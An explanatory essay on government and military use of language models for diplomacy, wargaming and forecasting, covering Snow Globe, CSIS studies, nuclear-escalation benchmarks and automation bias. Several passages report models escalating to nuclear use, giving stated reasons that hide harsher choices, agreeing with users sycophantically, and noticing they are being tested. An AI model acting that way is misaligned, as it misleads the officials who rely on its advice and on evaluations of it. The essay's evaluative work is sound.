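By early 2025 the State Department had a language model called StateChat, and the Pentagon had NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes such tools as capable assistants for summarizing data and generating text. The Pentagon later put commercial models on one portal, GenAI.mil, which 1.5 million of its workers were using by June 2026 (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). After the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal alongside Gemini, about three million military and civilian staff had access to all three (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). About half a million people were heavy users in September 2026 (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

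These counts do not distinguish a clerk who shortens an email from a planner who asks for ways to break a blockade. Less public evidence exists of work on military operations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a law blog post, quotes an order in which appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. That phrase could cover anything from translation to planning.

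The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in an April 2026 speech that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person was involved in writing the report, and that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024.

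Ellis also said in the speech that the CIA wants AI "coworkers" in all its analytic platforms within two years and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. According to Ellis, the coworkers would help draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, but would not do the analysts' thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of those conclusions has already received its advice.

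CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* reports that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned a pilot for early 2026. It would test tools for transcription, translation and document examination, and a chatbot for writing and summarizing. People would review all the output. In 2024 a federal advisory body had asked Canada's security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they used and planned to use, according to meadowlakeNOW.

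### How Snow Globe plays a crisis

Outsiders can closely examine one American trial, Snow Globe, because its builders released the code. The system automates the free-form political-military game, with language models playing the governments and, optionally, the control team. It was developed by the research lab of In-Q-Tel (IQT), a nonprofit investment firm that the CIA helped create. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how it works.

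A user writes a scenario or asks the control model to generate one from a short prompt. In the main example, Azuristan and Crimsonia are neighbors in Central Asia with ten and eight nuclear weapons, respectively. Tyriana, a mostly ethnic Crimsonian province of Azuristan, declares independence and asks Crimsonia for protection.

The user then gives each leader a persona, a short written description of their outlook. Azuristan's "dove" must avoid war at all costs and preserve the country's sovereignty if possible, while its "hawk" must preserve sovereignty even if that means starting a war. For each move, the program sends the language model the game record so far and the leader's persona, and asks what the leader does in response. Neither leader sees the other's plan. If a team plays a government, the program collects an answer from each member and has a designated leader combine them.

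The control model receives both plans and an instruction to combine them into a story of the next month. Goldhamer and Speier needed a group of people to supply the events of "Nature". Hogan and Brennen get similar events by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction. In one run with two doves, Azuristan's president offered talks and economic incentives to Tyriana, while Crimsonia's premier backed the province and proposed mediation. In the control model's story, several Tyrianan leaders had also defected to Azuristan and ethnic tension was rising elsewhere. The program adds this story to the record, and the next move begins.

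After the game, the user can ask the control model about the record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer or what lesson to draw. A person can take over any role, including control. If nobody does, language models write the moves, determine their consequences and interpret the result. In the SIGMA games, by contrast, human players could object that the control team was guessing about Hanoi.

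Hogan and Brennen tested the system's realism by changing the personas and running each combination 20 times. Each run had a single move that covered a year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 runs when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 may be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, but the jump to 14 is much too large to be luck. However, the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, so the test mostly shows that the model followed its instructions.

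Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. They still argue that repeated games can show how policies and personalities cause outcomes. This is true of outcomes inside the simulation, but they did not compare any of the results with real crises.

Hogan and Brennen report that the control model sometimes repeats itself or invents plans that the players never made. They don't want to remove its capacity for invention, because an open-ended game needs plausible made-up events. They also report that the system can't handle games that depend on exact positions on a complicated map.

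Snow Globe's main advantage over RAND's simulated leaders is convenience. In 1984, RAND expected to spend most of the year building fewer than half a dozen models of escalation, while a Snow Globe persona can be one sentence long. But unlike the rules of an Ivan, RAND's simulated Soviet leader, that sentence does not explain why a model chose war.

### Six players and their assistants

In April 2025, IQT and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation used Snow Globe to study how intelligence officers might work with AI. Six people discussed an invented crisis, each with an AI assistant. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, described the game in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. (The journal spells Brennen's name "Brennan".)

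In an earlier rehearsal, players had expected a small model to look up current events as ChatGPT could, and some became frustrated when it could not. For the April game, the organizers switched to a larger model, GPT-4o, and provided a guide with sample prompts. Players chose from six personas. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The other four differed in whether they favored the short or the long term, and detail or the big picture. Players used their assistants to get facts and explanations, compare courses of action, and draft recommendations.

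In the survey afterward, the average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and every respondent agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said that it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of the six participants would not be a whole number, however, and all the published figures fit a survey that only four people completed. The answers about accuracy also measured only respondents' impressions. Only the participant with the most experience of writing prompts asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. The others may have trusted the answers because they sounded right, which is how automation bias can begin.

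Brennan and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they are not trying to reproduce the expertise of human specialists. They found that long answers sometimes overwhelmed players and that the choice of model affects the advice. The small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned toward negotiation even when its persona called for something else, so an official who asked it for a hawkish opinion might not have received one.

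IQT has also linked Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises. Comparing simulated outcomes with real ones would come closer to validation than anything in the article, but a model's training data may already include how a famous crisis ended. Brennan and colleagues planned more games, with declassified documents and synthetic intelligence reports. The owner of the public code archived it on March 18, 2026, according to the project page for IQT Labs' *Snow Globe*. Work may have continued elsewhere. No official is known to have based a decision on a Snow Globe game.

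### Draft peace deals for Ukraine

The Futures Lab at CSIS, which the Pentagon helps fund, has tried AI on diplomacy as well as war. In February 2025, CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* described an attempt to use AI to draft peace agreements between Russia and Ukraine. According to the report, general support to CSIS paid for the work and it had no direct sponsor, so the Pentagon did not commission it.

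The researchers loaded a collection of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and another of 79 news articles about possible talks onto Scale AI's Donovan platform. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and a language model writes its answer from them. They asked the model in turn what past agreements had in common, what mattered in Ukraine, and what could block a deal. They then asked for three draft agreements.

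The minimal draft had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but no security guarantees. The moderate one added a buffer zone, international monitoring and Ukrainian neutrality. The most ambitious one included a mutual defense pact between Ukraine and Russia, which would have obliged Russia to defend the country it had invaded. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model replaced the pact with a promise that Ukraine would stay nonaligned but could join NATO later. The researchers wrote that it was unclear how these two terms fitted together.

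People who knew the subject caught these errors, which supports the lab's advice to have experts check the output. The episode offers less support for the lab's main finding, that territory and security guarantees would be central to any deal. CSIS notes that current talks and earlier scholarship agree with the model's output, but the model was summarizing articles about those same talks, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

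The language model has a smaller part in another of the lab's tools, CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*. Researchers used AI to help identify 20 possible terms of a peace agreement. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then scored, from 0 to 10, how well each term would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and how willing each party would be to bargain over it. As the user adds terms to a draft, the simulator shows whether any party's score has fallen below the minimum below which it would probably leave the talks. The simulator can also suggest better terms.

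Twenty terms that a draft can include or leave out make more than a million possible packages, which a computer can search far more thoroughly than a negotiator can. The scores are the weak part, as they were in Policon, the CIA's bargaining model. Suppose a party's satisfaction with a draft is calculated as the average of its scores for the terms, and the minimum it will accept is 5. A draft with terms that it scores 8, 6 and 2 passes with an average of 5.3. But if the term scored 2 is giving up a province, the party might walk out whatever it gained elsewhere, and this wouldn't show in the average.

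CSIS held a workshop with the Doha Forum on AI tools that mediators could use. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* suggests using AI for translation, summaries, scenarios and monitoring of agreements, and warns about threats to neutrality, the mediator's control and confidentiality. A mediator who loads one side's private concessions into a tool must be sure that the other side can't get them out. These projects have produced ideas and software, but no negotiator is known to have relied on either.

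### Builders as judges

The people who evaluated Snow Globe worked for its builder or for the CIA, the builder's partner. They published the software, their methods and some unflattering findings, which is more than the sponsors of most Cold War models did. But they did not compare players who had assistants with players who had none.

Outside testers have concentrated on other subjects. CSIS counted 54 studies of tests for language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, and the few that concerned defense mostly covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. It also found that the Pentagon had detailed guidelines for testing AI but no active collection of tests based on military work. CSIS warned that unless someone measures how the models behave, war games with AI players may look better than older ones without being better.

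CSIS wants the Pentagon to judge language models as it would a junior staff officer, by whether they understand a commander's intent and can handle ambiguity. It proposes a "Defense Benchmarking Suite" that its own lab would organize. The idea is sensible, but the lab would benefit from the work it recommends, as Pool's company could have benefited from new models after he criticized TEMPER.

Others want the government to take charge of evaluating AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to run standard tests instead of relying on suppliers or improvised trials. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says the greatest risk is the lack of a good framework for judging models before deployment.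 Congress has told the Pentagon to build a department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* reports that defense analysts find the law hard to enforce.

### A dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's government contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar language, and on February 26 the company refused. By early March the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

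Anthropic sued in two courts under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's evidence for its actions as "slim". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two-to-one majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

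Neither of the prohibited uses was advice to officials, yet the Pentagon lost a tool it had been using for two years because of the dispute. The 180 days ran out in early September, but on September 11 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was still under way.

The government reasonably fears that a supplier's terms could stop it from using a tool in the middle of a war. Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it wanted several suppliers. An agency with several suppliers could also compare their answers. But a company that may lose its government business over two restrictions has less reason to mention a third use that worries it. The builders of Cold War models seldom volunteered criticism, even though their sponsors had not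 threatened to ban them.

### What the rules on human judgment cover

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued on January 25, 2023. It requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the directive doesn't ban them. A language model that lists ways to respond to an attack and recommends one is not a weapon system. The directive doesn't specify how long an officer must consider such a recommendation, or whether the officer must see evidence that the model left out.

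The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to advice, but an aide who reads a model's summary and passes it to the president would count as a human in the loop. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. These two later statements cover the decision and its execution but not the advice that precedes it.

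The KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack would have complied with all these rules, because people collected the signs and wrote the reports, and the Politburo would have made any decision to go to war. The rules do not require anyone to tell a president that a machine drafted an option or estimated how an enemy would respond. The directive and the posture review are also executive policy, which an administration can change without Congress. If it did, a contract that allows any lawful use would not keep their limits in place.

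### Speed, options and dissent

Supporters first point to speed. In a 2025 scenario from Harvard's Belfer Center, an AI platform helps Secretary of State Marco Rubio handle a Chinese-Philippine incident at sea while he flies to Berlin. The platform shows that Chinese propaganda has not yet reported the incident, which leaves room for a quiet solution. Rubio's staff use it to draft messages, and they call Japan and Australia. Rubio approves a statement that avoids naming China, and the Philippine ship is free by the time the plane lands. In the scenario, work that once took hours or days of discussion between agencies is finished during the flight.

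The story and its happy ending are invented, but the benefit is plausible, since a government can miss a chance to calm a crisis while its offices exchange drafts. However, those exchanges also let the Pentagon or the CIA object to the State Department's plan. The platform would remove that criticism along with the delay if the other agencies no longer saw the draft before it went out.

Supporters also expect language models to help officials consider more options. In the April 2025 game, most survey respondents said the assistants gave them an idea they had not thought of. A language model can write another draft treaty in seconds, and nobody loses face by rejecting it. But the draft with the defense pact was new too, so someone still has to separate the good ideas from the bad ones. All the assistants in the game ran on the same model, so changing the persona would not necessarily reveal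 a mistake they shared.

The last reason is dissent, since a model will argue the opposing case whenever an official asks, with no career at stake. George Ball's memorandum against escalation in Vietnam waited a month for a formal discussion, and a junior official might not have dared to write it. A model's dissent is also easy to ignore, because nobody has to answer the model at the next meeting. It will probably help most when an official wants to be challenged.

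CSIS supports military use of AI but fears a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster". War on the Rocks argues that fluent, precise recommendations from AI may make officers defer too much, and that users need training to avoid trusting the tools too much or too little. It adds that the Pentagon's practice of testing a system once and using it indefinitely doesn't suit models that keep changing.

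Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a reason to keep up with rivals, but an army can also fall behind by adopting bad advice quickly. To find out whether the advice is good, CSIS recommends having people do the same task with and without AI and comparing the results. IQT and the CIA could have tried this in their April 2025 game by giving assistants to only three of the six players, although a game that small could have detected only a very large difference.

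## Tests of language models as strategists and forecasters

In the CIA's Snow Globe game, six people talked through one invented crisis with AI assistants. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, simulated 21 crises without human players. Each crisis was between two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and each power was led by a language model (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash). Each pair of different models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

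Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then produced a signal announcing what its country would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Both sides moved at the same time. The program then gave territory to the side that had acted more forcefully, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

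In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In the Cold War games that Pauly studied, officials and officers used nuclear weapons in 2 games out of 26. The models' nuclear moves ranged from alerts to strikes, and the opponent backed down after only a quarter of the 268 whose aftermath Payne could observe. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

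GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and used nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its appearances. With one, it used them in every appearance and won six games out of eight. In one of those wins, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12 and wrote in its notes that GPT-5.2's restraint was a sign that its "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline came with its own scenario. Still, tests using only the open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look cautious.

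No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation, since a side that conceded lost ground to any opponent that did not. Some scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line in its notes as a reason to press on. League and Dawson could not tell whether escalation in their border game came from the objectives or from the models' training, and the same doubt applies here. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

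### How the question changes the answer

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of using a game. The team, again from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models DeepSeek, ERNIE and GLM. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The researchers asked every version of every question five times, shuffled the options each time, and did not designate any answer as correct.

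The models recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent of them it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see that the same model could have given different advice. The models almost never expressed uncertainty by declining to answer. Even GLM, which had the most trouble answering, refused 5 times in more than 47,000 attempts and failed to give a valid answer about 200 times. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions but also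 recommended nuclear strikes most often, so consistency is not proof of good judgment.

How often the models chose a nuclear option depended more on which country they advised than on how the scenario was worded. They chose one 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Extra sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the difference between countries a bias, because governments have different nuclear policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

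The same group's 2025 benchmark, which asked about conventional force, had given the opposite result. Jensen and colleagues found that when the only choices were force and restraint, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. The two benchmarks used different questions and different models, so both patterns may be real, but an agency could not safely assume that either would hold for a new model or a new kind of crisis.

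The answer options also affected the results. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 often recommended force when the only alternative was restraint. Once the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, it mostly chose the threat. In 2026 the team checked its lists of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Arms control negotiators spend much of their time on such conditions, so a question that allows only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" leaves out what an official would most want advice on.

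The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The opponent could not retaliate, a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. In a version where the model's side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese.

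Touchent then kept the English prompt but told the models which language to reason in. Claude launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93 percent when told to reason in English. Touchent suspects that Japanese vocabulary is linked to the memory of the atomic bombings, although no answer mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The rise to 93 percent from 40 percent without the instruction is just as notable, because the instruction only told the model to do all its analysis in the language of the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

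GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 tests, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis of up to 40 turns | In 64 percent of its appearances, and every time there was a deadline |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Recommend one of five responses to a written crisis | In fewer than 2 percent of answers |
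| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch is certain to win | In 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on language and scenario |

In Touchent's game a launch brought victory at no risk, in Payne's the less forceful side lost ground, and in the benchmark there was nothing to win. The studies also count different things, whole games in one case and single answers in the others, but that explains only part of such a wide gap in their results. Describing a model as "escalatory" gives very little indication of how it would advise a government unless the description includes the rules it played under.

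### Models beside human players

A few studies compare models with people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students at American universities had used in exercises on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The second-round result was hardly better than chance, since each menu had three to six actions and random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time.

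This doesn't show that the models judged badly, because the students were not experienced diplomats and two groups of students might not have agreed with each other much more often. The models' explanations are more worrying. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, yet across the exercises their stated reasons focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk. An official who read only the reasons could have missed that the advice was getting tougher.

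The best-known early comparison with professionals used models that companies have since replaced. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams of national security experts, 107 in all, and to teams simulated by language models. The human and simulated teams agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the simulated teams were depended partly on whether the model wrote out a discussion among the players or only stated the team's moves. The simulated players responded little to one another in these discussions, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not make them behave like different people.

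In another early game, held in December 2023, George Mason University simulated a crisis in the Taiwan Strait with two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and one run by generative AI. Staff members played China. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people kept escalating while the AI played defensively. This was only one game, and the institute called for more because the AI was not reliable enough.

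*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) did the most to start the worry about escalation. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, with no human players. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without any conflict.

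Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in these runs, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. The rate was about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one strike.

The ranking of the models did not last in later tests. Claude 2 was among the least inclined to escalate in 2024. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 percent of its appearances, though it never launched an all-out nuclear war. The games had different rules, so the comparison doesn't measure how the Claude models changed, but it does show that a company's good result with one model is weak evidence about the next.

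Simple changes by users also reduced escalation in one test. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and adjusted its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to consider de-escalation first cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

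Their result helps users who want restraint and ask for it. But if fifty words can make a model's choices less aggressive, fifty other words can probably make them more aggressive, and the person writing the prompt may want a justification for force. Scores still rose over the 14 days with either remedy. A low temperature makes answers more predictable but no wiser. In the 2025 benchmark, the researchers ran the open models at a temperature of zero, and those models still gave very different advice.

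### Forecasts on questions without answers

Forecasts, unlike advice, eventually turn out right or wrong, and on this test language models have improved but still trail the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In its first comparison in 2024, expert forecasters, known as superforecasters, clearly beat the best language model. A year later, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median forecast from the general public had dropped from second place to 22nd.

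In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The institute had earlier projected that this would happen in November. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent, relevant news, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

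A system is "statistically level" with the superforecasters if the data do not show that either is more accurate, though a small real difference could still exist. For Cassi's system, the institute calculated a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41 percent of such tests. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

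ForecastBench prevents leakage, in which a forecaster gets access to the answer, by asking only about events that have not yet happened. Tests on past events are much harder to protect because the model's training text may include the outcome, and a search tool may return an article written after the event. AIA Forecaster, another AI system, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 when its developers tested it on two rounds of questions with known answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls the two indistinguishable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, notes that leaks affected 1.65 percent of the search results.

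Even a small share of leaked results matters, because a forecast may draw on many searches. If each forecast used ten results and the leaks fell at random, about 15 percent of forecasts would include at least one leaked result, which could easily account for a lead of 0.003. The developers also tested their system on live questions, but they said the 64 markets covered were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

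ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and ACLED, a collection of data on political violence events. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or predict events. AI systems drew level with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. These are the easier kind for AI systems because they reward looking up figures and working out base rates. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

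Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the institute estimates how hard each set of questions was and adjusts the scores, and it admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is correct. In the spring of 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' score on market questions at 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059. The July result made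 those figures out of date, but the objection to the 2024 baseline still applies.

On ForecastBench's market questions, both human and machine forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) compared the benchmark's 527 forecasters in August with someone who copied that price. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the copier. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, at the usual 5 percent standard, about 26 of 527 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An official who wants to know whether a particular general will rebel may find no market to copy, and it is hard to tell from these scores how well a system would do without one.

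### What a good score leaves out

A good Brier score does not guarantee good calibration. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible crises happen. One forecaster gives 80 percent to 20 cases, of which 16 happen, and 5 percent to the other 80, of which 4 happen. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.07. A second forecaster gives 100 percent to the same 20 cases and zero to the rest, which is overconfident, but still scores 0.08.

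Overconfidence worsens the forecaster's average score by only 0.01, less than the 0.017 gap between the best AI and the superforecasters earlier in 2026. Yet someone who relied on those forecasts would not have prepared for four crises that happened. An average score close to the superforecasters' does not rule out this kind of error, so an agency should also count how often events happened after a system had called them nearly certain or nearly impossible.

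*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) follows part of this advice. It covers 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, splits each model's error into components, and compares the model with a forecast that ignores the content of every question. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model did better on politics and government than on economics and finance. That is encouraging for diplomats, but the economic questions may have been harder, since they often required predicting which narrow range a figure would fall into.

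### When people take the machine's word

Even a well-calibrated adviser can do harm if its users stop thinking, and checking an unreliable adviser's advice greatly reduces the harm it does. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants carried out an identification task set in a national security context, with help from either a person or an AI system. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task and whether they described the helper as highly competent or less so.

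People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. If the pattern holds inside governments, the greatest risk comes from officials who have used a chatbot for a few months and feel comfortable with it. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI, but argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend mainly on whether states trust their ability to strike back after an attack. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to automate in dangerous ways, even if it understands the technology well.

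Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defenses. They warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Pilots and air defense crews train for years on their systems, but an official using a new chatbot has no comparable training.

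Automation bias is difficult to study in foreign policy because deferring to a machine is not always a mistake. Suppose an official is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, an AI adviser is right on 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 38 questions in 100, and the adviser will be right on 24 of those. An official who knew only these figures would do best to defer every time. Deferring is harmful in the other 14 cases, where the official was right and perhaps had the evidence to prove it. Experimenters can find those cases in an identification task, which has a correct answer, but nobody can find them among recommendations on whether to recognize a breakaway province.

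Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would make these cases harder to catch, because the official would mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion. The crisis tests barely measure this. Payne's and Touchent's games had no human user for the models to agree with. In the 2026 benchmark, every question about arms control or acquiring nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion. The researchers wrote no version without it, so Jensen and colleagues cannot say whether it swayed the answers. Fifty words of instruction can halve a model's escalation score, which suggests that a user's wishes would have a considerable effect.

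### Neither a real crisis nor a real adviser

None of the crisis tests compares a model's advice with what would have happened if a government had followed it. Replaying a famous crisis does not solve this, because a model that recommends a blockade of Cuba in 1962 might be reasoning well or repeating what it has read. Asking about a new crisis before the outcome is known, as forecasters do, allows predictions to be scored but not advice, because the government can take only one course and nobody sees how the others would have turned out.

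Models may also behave differently in a test than in use. In the 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the countries were named after colors, which was a strong hint. The hint was even stronger in Payne's games. In its private notes, Claude explained one aggressive move by writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and elsewhere it referred to its "role as aggressor". A person who wrote such notes would know that it was a game.

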